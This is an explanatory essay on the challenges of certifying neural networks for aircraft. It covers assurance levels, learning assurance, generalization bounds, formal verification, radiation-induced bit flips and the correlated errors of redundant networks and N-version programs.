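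Some researchers have measured test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code, but Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, report that counting neurons does not cover behavior the way counting lines does. In the common type of network described above, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and each combination of these states gives a different formula for the output. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Two test inputs could in principle turn every neuron on once and off once while testing only two combinations.

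### The right code for the wrong function

Development assurance can show that the installed code computes the trained function. Engineers feed the same inputs to the original model and the compiled code, then compare the outputs, treating the model's as correct. Transferring the model faithfully to the aircraft's processor still takes work.

Checking the code against the trained model cannot show that the model will be correct on the inputs it meets in use. Luettig and colleagues built a system that identifies the color of LEDs in an aircraft from their voltages at a series of currents. The classifier correctly identified every LED in its training and validation data. The researchers later measured more LEDs to study the effect of temperature, and the new batch included a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. The classifier confused the two, and a second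 network for flagging unfamiliar devices did not flag the new type.

Similarly, an image-recognition network from Daedalean mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape.

### How far existing standards reach

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless argue that existing standards are enough for Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. They assume that training ends before software development begins and that the weights stay fixed in service. They also assume that the trained model enters the software process as low-level requirements, an approach they take from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. The remaining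 work is mostly writing high-level requirements and testing against them, which is possible for a network.

The argument works because Level D requires so little. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace describes Level D software as a "black box". Engineers test it against its requirements, but they examine very little of the implementation and do not have to show that it lacks unintended functions. This is reasonable for a minor failure condition, because ordinary testing can check whether the software meets the probability limit.

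The FAA has accepted a network on this basis. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of a slower algorithm. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a means of compliance at Level D. The case was favorable because the pilot makes the decision and the older algorithm can supply a correct answer for any test input.

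The missing links start to matter at Level C. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried to reach that level with a sign reader that could alert the crew or brake automatically when an aircraft taxis past a holding-position sign without permission. They used two networks with different architectures, trained on images from different flight simulators, and a conventional monitor that withholds the output when the networks disagree.

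They examined 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. They met 14 directly, mostly through peer review and tests of the models. They covered another four, which concern tests of the executable code, by testing only the models. For the remaining five they appealed to the architecture, and their detailed table identifies four of these:

- reporting requirements that first arise during design;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones;
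- covering the low-level requirements with tests;
- executing every statement.

In conventional software, these are the checks most likely to expose unintended behavior. The study did not measure statement coverage because full coverage would have been easy to achieve and would have meant little. The case for Level C therefore depends on the two networks failing on different inputs. The design lowers each network's assurance level to D, and no network in the study met Level C by itself.

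Dmitriev and colleagues developed a partial replacement for traceability. They tagged each image with the conditions it shows, so reviewers can see whether a required condition has no images. In one data set, 48 of 552 images are tagged for snow. The tags link requirements to data but not to anything the network has learned. They also don't show whether 48 simulated images of snow are enough. Even if the 48 images were independent test cases and the network got every one right, its error rate in snow could still be about 6 percent.

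The industry group AVSI had already called current guidance "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. Its main reason is that a training set cannot replace a specification, because nobody can guarantee that the set is complete or even representative. Human review also becomes less reliable, since imperceptible changes to an image may alter the model's output. Goodloe raises a similar objection about specifications but contributed to the AVSI study, so the two sources are not independent.

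In 2021 a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE published a statement of concerns as AIR6988 and ER-022. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own. The Level D analysis is compatible with that conclusion. Engineers can satisfy the objectives for a network, but doing so gives them less confidence than it would for conventional code.

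AVSI adds that this loss of confidence also weakens the case for running identical software on several computers, which protects only against hardware failures.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's learning assurance is meant to supply the missing evidence by targeting errors that arise in data and training rather than from bugs in the code. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of these errors. An approximation error occurs when the chosen architecture cannot represent the desired function, however well engineers train it. An estimation error occurs when the training examples are an imperfect sample of the possible inputs. An optimization error occurs when the training algorithm stops at a function that is not the best one for those examples.

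In outline, the process that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe has these steps:

1. Engineers write requirements for the component, including its performance and its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, check it against the operational design domain, and split it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose an architecture and train the model, with records that let an auditor reconstruct how each version came about.
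4. They verify the trained model's accuracy, its response to small disturbances and its performance on data it has not seen.
5. They convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft, and apply the ordinary software and hardware standards to it.
6. They verify the installed component against the requirements and return it to the normal process for the whole system.

Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, forming a W.

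The hardest objective in the fourth step is probably LM-04, which calls for quantified generalization bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse the model can be on new inputs than on the data its developers have. If R is the true error rate and R̂ the measured one, the bound has the form

R ≤ R̂ + ε,

and it holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ. With a separate test set, engineers can compute ε from the number of test cases alone, as in Hoeffding's inequality. With training data they cannot, because the algorithm chose the function precisely for its good performance on those examples. The bound then has to allow for every function the algorithm might have chosen. If there are N of them and n independent examples, the simplest version is

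ε = √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ functions, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million training images, ε comes to 3.3. The bound is then that the error rate is no more than 330 percentage points above the measured one, which is true of any network. Reducing ε to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images. Some bounds are tighter because they take account of which function the training found, but Luettig and colleagues still describe predicting performance on unseen data as an open research problem. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically combine such theory with extensive testing on varied data.

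EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find concrete means of complying with these objectives, according to its notice of the results, *Artificial Intelligence*. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied, among other questions, how to judge whether data are representative and what can guarantee generalization. They tried promising methods on toy problems and then on aviation cases. EASA says the work ended in 2024 with recommendations and a generic development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. The pipeline gives applicants steps to follow, which the objectives alone do not, but it does not by itself make a bound tight enough for a critical function.

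The LED system gives some idea of how hard the objectives are to meet. Luettig and colleagues compared their development work with EASA's list and found 13 objectives they had not covered. Some were plans and procedures outside the project's scope, but the 13 also included LM-04 and the objective to verify that the data suit the operational design domain. They wrote that reliable methods for the second are lacking and that nobody can say how much data is enough. Their classifier has one hidden layer and takes a short list of voltages as input, and the objectives would be far harder to meet for a camera network. The two objectives apply to emergency lighting at Level A, which the researchers also had in mind, but not to cabin lighting at Level D.

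Limiting a model's operating environment can make generalization easier. Durand and colleagues deliberately train Xwing's runway detector on every runway it will encounter in operation, so it never has to recognize a new one. It still has to cope with new lighting, weather and surface wear.

The FAA has a more basic objection to ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard that adopts the W-shaped process. It thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on evaluating the model they install. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants requirements and evidence for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to input changes. The objection is fair, because a team could follow every step and still produce a network that misclassifies objects.

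### What formal verification adds

Formal verification can give direct evidence about a finished model by proving that a stated rule holds for every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one input. In a network with on-off neurons, the output is a linear function of the input for any fixed combination of on and off neurons. A solver can therefore search through the combinations and determine exactly whether any input in the region breaks the rule. The Reluplex algorithm works this way, and AVSI reports its successful use on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

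The method can find mistakes that tests might miss. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with a similar tool, Marabou. The analysis showed that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, as intended, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The engineers could check this because they could write down what the network should do.

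EASA and Collins explored how such proofs could support learning assurance in the ForMuLA project, whose report was published in April 2023. According to Cofer, they matched formal methods to EASA's objectives and tried them on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. They checked the network for stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. Monotonicity would mean, for example, that a reading indicating more wear never lengthens the predicted life. That rule comes from physics, so engineers do not have to infer it from the training data.

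Network size is the main practical obstacle. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, while even a simple network for recognizing handwritten digits may have 630,016. AVSI reports that one later tool was up to 200 times faster than Reluplex and that another was 20 times faster than that. In the worst case, however, each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a 4,000-fold speedup allows only 12 more neurons. Real problems are often easier than the worst case, but in 2023 Cofer still judged that complex networks could not satisfy the objectives for unintended behavior. He thought simple networks with a few numerical inputs might be suitable even at Level A.

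For networks with few inputs, dense testing can sometimes replace a proof. If five inputs have 100 relevant values each, there are ten billion combinations, and a computer that checks a million a second would finish in about three hours. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, which is too many to check this way.

Even with faster solvers, engineers would still need to specify a rule to prove. For a camera network, they can require that small changes to the pixels of a given image not change the answer. A proof of this rule covers only images that differ slightly from that one. It does not show that the original answer was right or that the network would be correct on a different runway. Formal verification therefore adds most where the desired behavior is easiest to specify.

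### Are conventional requirements any better?

Supporters of learned components can reply that the requirements for conventional software are incomplete too. DO-178C starts from requirements that system engineers have already validated, so it offers little protection if those requirements are wrong, as they may have been for the 737 MAX.

The FAA and NASA have supported a framework that addresses this problem explicitly. Its three Overarching Properties can replace a fixed list of objectives. Intent means that the defined behavior correctly and completely captures what people want. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined behavior under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation beyond the defined behavior has no unacceptable effect on safety. Developers argue for each property and support the argument with evidence that suits their technology.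 AVSI thinks the framework fits machine learning well but warns that it doesn't make any of the properties easier to establish.

Luettig and colleagues applied it to their emergency lighting and found gaps in their own argument. They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete, had no measure of whether they had tested enough, and could not be sure they had thought of every cause of unintended behavior. Developers of conventional software also have trouble showing that such a list is complete, but they can at least trace requirements and measure code coverage to judge their testing and look for causes of unintended behavior.

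The reply is strongest for perception, where part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. A conventional program that looks for runways by their edges and colors would also lack a full definition of a runway. Aviation also accepts some equipment on statistical evidence. According to Luettig and colleagues, one way to get an automatic landing system approved involves at least 46 successful approaches. If none failed, that would support a success rate of about 95 percent with 90 percent confidence. A network could pass the same kind of trial, but 95 percent is far below what critical functions require.

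For more demanding targets than these, it matters whether people can read the requirements. A pilot who reviews the altitude program can see the figure of 200 feet and object that the tone would sound constantly in turbulence. Engineers can then add the missing case, trace the change to a few lines of code and test it. Nobody can review a million weights this way, and inspecting the training images does not reveal which features the network relies on. Luettig and colleagues discovered the gap in their classifier only because the batch happened to include the wrong kind of green LED.

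## What does hardware assurance protect against?

Hardware assurance is meant to protect against processor design flaws and bit flips caused by radiation, which can make an output wrong, and against correct outputs that arrive too late to be useful. These problems can occur even when software assurance has shown that the installed program computes the trained function.

### The rules for airborne electronics

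The main standard, DO-254, dates from 2000 and resembles DO-178C. Under it, engineers write requirements for a device, review the design and test the result. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) and the FAA's counterpart, *AC 20-152A*, add objectives for electronics at Levels A to C.

For a chip that the equipment maker designs or configures, applicants must validate every requirement and verify the timing across variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing. At Levels A and B, they must also trace the detailed design to the requirements and define how the chip should behave in abnormal conditions. A custom circuit for running neural networks fits this process fairly well. It multiplies and adds numbers on a fixed schedule, so engineers can specify it exactly.

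Commercial chips are harder to assure because their makers usually don't share the design data. EASA therefore concentrates on how the applicant selects and uses the chip. The applicant has to assess the maker's list of known errors and include the chip's failure modes in the system safety assessment. At Levels A and B, the applicant must also show that unused functions cannot disturb the ones in use, and must plan for accidental changes to critical settings. EASA concedes that no one can practically verify every configuration of a complex chip.

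### Why processors for large networks are hard to assess

A camera network may need billions of multiplications for each image, so developers want multicore or graphics processors. EASA classes both as complex.

*Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware* (Berthon, Mutuel and Marchand, 2020), a study for the FAA, describes a commercial component as generally a black box whose user can control the inputs and observe the outputs. DO-254 lets applicants offer service experience as supporting evidence, including experience outside aviation. But *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues) points out that a neural network uses even a well-established chip differently, which makes the chip's past record less relevant. For example, a graphics chip may have spent millions of hours rendering video games without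 running the mix of instructions that a runway detector needs.

Programs on different cores of a multicore processor can also delay each other, because the cores share memory, a fast cache and the connections between them. A neural network processing 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each image. If it takes 25 milliseconds alone but 40 when another core is using the memory heavily, it will fall behind. Under EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), applicants identify the channels through which programs can interfere and verify that their countermeasures work. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is the American equivalent.

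EASA exempts graphics processors and co-processors if another core controls them and they connect only through conventional avionics data buses. A graphics processor that shares memory with the main cores, as in many compact chips, is not exempt.

Developers sometimes take the drastic step of disabling three of a processor's four cores for certification, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Future of Avionics*, which describes a white paper by Intel and Daedalean. Intel now sells an evidence package for one processor family and says it supports certification up to Level A. Both companies have products to sell, but the package suggests that the obstacle is partly commercial, since the chip maker has the missing information. Timing faults are among the easier faults to catch during operation, because a simple timer can reject a late result without analyzing the image.

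### What a flipped bit does

*AMC 20-152A* does not cover bit flips caused by radiation. EASA usually handles them separately in each certification project.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Suppose a weight is 0.5. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by 0.00000006, which is harmless. Flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit makes it about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would outweigh every other number in the calculation. The original value matters too, since flipping the highest exponent bit of 2 gives 0.

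Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, measured this effect in ResNet8, a small image classifier. They flipped one chosen bit in 65,536 intermediate values of a layer and recorded the accuracy after each flip. Depending on the original value, the flip made almost no difference or caused a sharp drop in accuracy. Weights can be just as sensitive. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites an experiment in which single flips in the highest bits of weights made a network's output nearly random.

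How long a fault lasts and how much damage it does depend on where it occurs. The network computes new activations (intermediate values) for every image, so a bit flip in an activation normally affects one frame. A bit flip in a weight affects every frame until the memory is rewritten. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on a redundant accelerator for satellites, points out that a fault in the control logic can do wider damage because a scheduler directs many arithmetic units at once.

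### Faults in a proton beam and in simulation

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a commercial board in a proton beam. The board ran an image classifier, with no added protection, on ten pictures that it had classified correctly before the test. It reloaded the accelerator and the model after every 100 classifications.

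The workload stopped seven times, and recovery required anything from restarting a process to cycling the power. Twice the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it made 61 correct classifications and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The wrong answers came at the normal pace for about 0.9 seconds, until the scheduled reload. The system log, power readings and a memory test showed nothing unusual, but the memory test covered only 0.5 percent of memory and ran before the classifications began.

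The beam was far more intense than radiation in flight, so these counts do not give a failure rate for an aircraft. They do show that checking whether a computer is running is a poor way to check its answers. The episode might have lasted much longer without the reload.

Software experiments are cheaper and let researchers choose the fault. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) searched for the most damaging pairs of weight bits and the worst moments in a drive to flip them. The faults caused unwanted acceleration, lane departures and collisions. Because the search looked for the worst cases, the results show how severe the consequences can be, but not how often they would occur.

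To estimate how often bit flips cause errors, engineers need to know what share of random flips changes the answer. Bires and colleagues group values that react similarly to a flip and sample from each group. This cut the number of fault injections needed by an average factor of 45 for activations and 11 for weights. Like most such studies, theirs assumes that only one bit flips at a time, but in a real chip a single particle can flip several neighboring bits.

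Engineers can then multiply the share of flips that are harmful by the rate at which flips occur to estimate the hazardous rate. *Safe-NEureka* cites a rate of 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day for one type of memory in geostationary orbit. A network with a million 32-bit weights would have about 0.15 flips a day there, or 0.006 an hour. If one flip in a thousand changed an answer that mattered, the hazardous rate would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Radiation at an airliner's altitude is different, and the one-in-a-thousand share is only an assumption, but engineers can measure both.

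### Remedies for physical faults

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each number. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit and detects two. The driver-assistance study used pairs of flips because this kind of memory cannot correct them. A well-designed system could still reload the weights from a protected copy when the memory detects such an error. Error correction in memory does not help with faults in the arithmetic or control circuits.

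Range checks catch some of these bit flips. Engineers record the range of values that normally occur in each layer and limit any value outside that range. This would catch the jump from 0.5 to 10³⁸ but miss the change from 0.5 to −0.5. Storing numbers as 8-bit integers also limits the size of errors, since one flip can change such a number by at most 128 steps.

A small second network can also monitor the main network for the abnormal patterns that faults produce. Forsberg and colleagues describe one by Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid that detected critical errors in a network for recognizing road signs. It is small enough to triplicate with little overhead, but it has to be trained, so it shares some of the main network's assurance problems.

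The most general remedy is triple redundancy, in which three copies compute the answer and a voter takes the majority. Forsberg and colleagues consider that this typically takes too many resources for large networks. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits are set by a configuration memory. A flipped bit in that memory changes the circuit itself, so designers should also rewrite the memory regularly, but few do. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviewed 47 papers, of which only 15 discussed radiation. Only one research group had combined triple redundancy with regular rewriting and tested the result in a radiation beam.

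These remedies work because a healthy copy of the network supplies a reference, so engineers can detect that a fault has changed the output without knowing what the image shows. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of results from end to end. For example, a system could regularly process a stored picture whose correct output is known. A picture of a truck would have exposed the run of "bird" answers.

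### The same model on a different computer

A model can also behave differently on the aircraft even when no part is faulty. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. A compiler may reorder operations, or combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once. Developers often also quantize a network, which rounds its numbers to fewer bits to save time and power.

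In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose that a model's semantics are preserved if the onboard version still meets every performance limit that the trained model met. This test is less strict than requiring the aircraft's computer to reproduce every output exactly, which would tie engineers to one version of the training software and every detail of how it calculates.

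Their method divides the allowed error between training and implementation. If the trained model's output is never more than a from the truth, and the onboard output is never more than b from the trained model's, then the onboard error is at most

a + b.

If the limit is 1.0 and the largest measured error is 0.55, the onboard version may differ by up to about 0.45. Valot and colleagues calculate this margin for each performance measure and apply the smallest. A tiny difference can change a classifier's answer when two scores are nearly equal, so for classifiers they recalculate the accuracy with the scores shifted by the margin.

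Researchers from Airbus Helicopters and the French laboratory ONERA tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The smallest margin was 0.008, and they compared outputs on 4,288 samples.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
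| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with a shorter fraction (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

At full precision, the difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the margin. However, the test used only 4,288 samples. Even if they were independent, by the rule of three the difference could still exceed the margin on as many as one input in 1,400. More samples would be easy to add, because the test compares two computers and needs no labeled data. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work could prove the margin mathematically. They had to build the onboard version of this network by hand because the open-source code generators they considered did not support one of its operations.

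### Three channels and one mistake

Suppose that an aircraft has three identical channels for finding the runway, each with its own computer and a copy of the same network. Random faults make each channel fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a perfect voter accepts any answer that two channels share. If all three work at takeoff and faults are independent, the probability that at least two fail during a one-hour flight is

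3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is below the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, and a single channel would be about 33,000 times worse.

The result depends on the channels failing independently. If one fault in a thousand struck all three, for instance through a shared power supply, the rate would be at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. A design error in a commercial chip could have the same effect if all three computers used that chip, which is why EASA asks applicants to look for common failure modes. The average rate would also rise, to 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, if failed channels went unnoticed for 100 hours. Engineers can deal with both problems by separating the channels and testing them before each flight.

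Now suppose the network misreads the scene once in 10,000 approaches, and each flight has one approach. All three channels then output the same wrong answer, and the voter passes it on. Separate cameras would help with a dirty lens, but all three would still face the same low sun. The probability of a wrong answer remains 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 100,000 times the catastrophic limit.

With one channel, the misreading and the random faults would have totaled 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Tripling the hardware reduces the total by 9 percent, to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

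Hardware assurance can make the proposal's hardware premise credible, at least when engineers can get enough information about the processor. But redundancy, error detection and comparison with the trained model all use the model's output as the reference, so they cannot detect when that output is wrong for the scene.

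## Do redundant networks fail independently?

Three copies of one network give the same wrong answer to the same scene, so voting among them cannot correct the error. An obvious alternative is to use three different networks. Software engineers have tried this with conventional programs since the late 1970s, calling it N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer.

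Suppose three networks are each wrong on one case in a thousand, and their errors are independent. Any given pair is then wrong together on one case in a million, and all three are wrong together on one in a billion. A majority vote fails when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens on about three cases in a million.

### What a small correlation costs

The correlation between two networks' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks are wrong on exactly the same cases. If each has error rate p, the probability that both are wrong is

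p² + ρp(1 − p).

For two networks with an error rate of 10⁻³, this gives:

| Error correlation | Probability that both are wrong | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 times |

If two networks each have an error rate p of 0.1 percent and their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.1, then when the first network is wrong, the second is also wrong about 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, it would be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. When ρ is much larger than p, the joint error rate is roughly ρp. For a given ρ, adding the second network therefore reduces the error rate by a factor of at most 1/ρ, however accurate the two networks are.

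Two networks with error rates of 10⁻⁵ each would have a joint error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ if they were independent. To keep the joint rate below 10⁻⁹, the correlation between their errors could be no higher than 0.00009. Confirming such a low correlation takes about as many cases as measuring the joint error rate directly. By the rule of three, that is three billion cases without a joint error. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at this level, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

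### Why separate designs share hard cases

Errors can be correlated even if the developers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a model that applies equally well to networks. They consider all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and define the difficulty θ(x) of each input x as the share of those programs that fail on it.

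If a developer picks two programs at random, the probability that both fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the joint failure probability is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1 percent of approaches face a low sun, and that one in ten of the networks a developer might train misreads any given low-sun approach, while none misreads any other. The average error rate is then 10⁻³. Two networks are both wrong on 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, of all approaches, the figure in the table for a correlation of 0.1. The two networks fail independently on any given low-sun approach. Their failures are correlated across all approaches because one network's failure indicates a hard approach, on which the other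 is also more likely to fail.

In this example, adding networks reduces errors slowly. A majority vote of three networks is wrong on 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, and a vote of five on 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. But when more than half of the possible networks misread an input, voting raises the error rate on that input. If 60 percent of networks misread a scene, a majority of three misreads it 65 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the number of networks grows. The overall error rate of the vote therefore approaches the share of inputs that more than half of the possible networks misread.

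Developers can improve the odds by using deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input. The joint failure probability becomes

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair is more reliable than two versions that fail independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that a negative covariance seems unlikely in practice, but that the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case. For systems that need two correct versions out of three, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods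 without unverifiable assumptions.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

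The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. For example, one program from Virginia failed on 2,297 tests and one from California on 936. They failed together on 325 tests, compared with two expected by chance, and the correlation between their failures is 0.22.

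About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

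Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the development process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and thought the problem was too small for designs to differ much. They also cited their own later experiment, in which the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair.

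In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder tests. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voter compares outputs. Some of their own programs had failed on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, so in their view the six programs had practically the same design.

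The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a NASA-led replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. They report that it used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and that its results also contradicted the assumption of independent failures. All these experiments used students, so it remained unclear whether professional teams would share fewer mistakes.

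AI coding agents have since made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. When these were run on a million random cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

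Using different programming languages did not remove the overlap in failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, and the two differ if the points form an obtuse triangle.

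### Shared errors in trained models

These experiments concern hand-written programs, whose errors come from a misunderstanding or a slip, whereas a network's errors come largely from its data and architecture. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, directly measured error correlations between trained models in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025).

In one experiment, several kinds of model were trained on the same 2,000 small photographs and tested on 500 others. Two convolutional networks, the type long standard in computer vision, made strongly correlated errors, as did two simpler neural networks. The convolutional networks' errors were weakly correlated with those of the other models.

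They found more widespread correlation among large language models they had adapted to classify financial news, and they attribute this to the models' similar architecture. In a third experiment, they trained eight models to predict house prices and withheld a different input variable from each. The errors of all eight were still moderately to strongly correlated.

The results are rough. Li and colleagues deliberately left the models inaccurate to save computing time and get more varied errors. A test on 500 images can reveal a strong correlation but cannot distinguish a correlation of 0.001 from zero. For classifiers, they also used a different measure of correlation from the one in the formula above, so engineers cannot use their values in that formula. The experiments do suggest that a second network of the same general type, trained on the same data, will repeat many of the first one's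 mistakes. The weakly correlated alternatives, such as logistic regression, are poor at recognizing objects in images, so using one as a second voter would increase diversity but greatly reduce accuracy.

### Which differences reduce shared errors

The easiest way to get a second network is to retrain the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the examples. This amounts to drawing two programs from Eckhardt and Lee's population. Adding the second network can remove errors that depend on chance in one training run, but images that are hard because of the architecture or the data remain hard for both networks.

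Changing the *architecture* should help more, provided the new one is really different. Li and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with different numbers of layers and found that the networks' errors were still strongly correlated.

Different *training data* can remove a gap only if the second data set covers it. Using two flight simulators, as Dmitriev and colleagues did for their runway-sign readers, protects against the quirks of either one. But if neither data set contains snow, both networks may fail in snow. Both of Luettig and colleagues' networks similarly failed on the unfamiliar green LED.

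Many developers also adapt the same public pretrained model to their task, so two teams can inherit the same defect without sharing their own data. Li and colleagues list shared foundation models among the main sources of correlation. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to using one language model to check another, because the two often share a training lineage and blind spots. They are promoting their own system, in which physics-based software makes the final decision.

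Engineers can also give each channel a slightly different view of the scene. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made programs from the 1986 study fail, altered them slightly and reran the programs. Depending on the fault, the program failed again 0 to 99 percent of the time. Placing two cameras a meter apart may similarly prevent a shared error that depends on the exact pixels, but it will not prevent one caused by the low sun.

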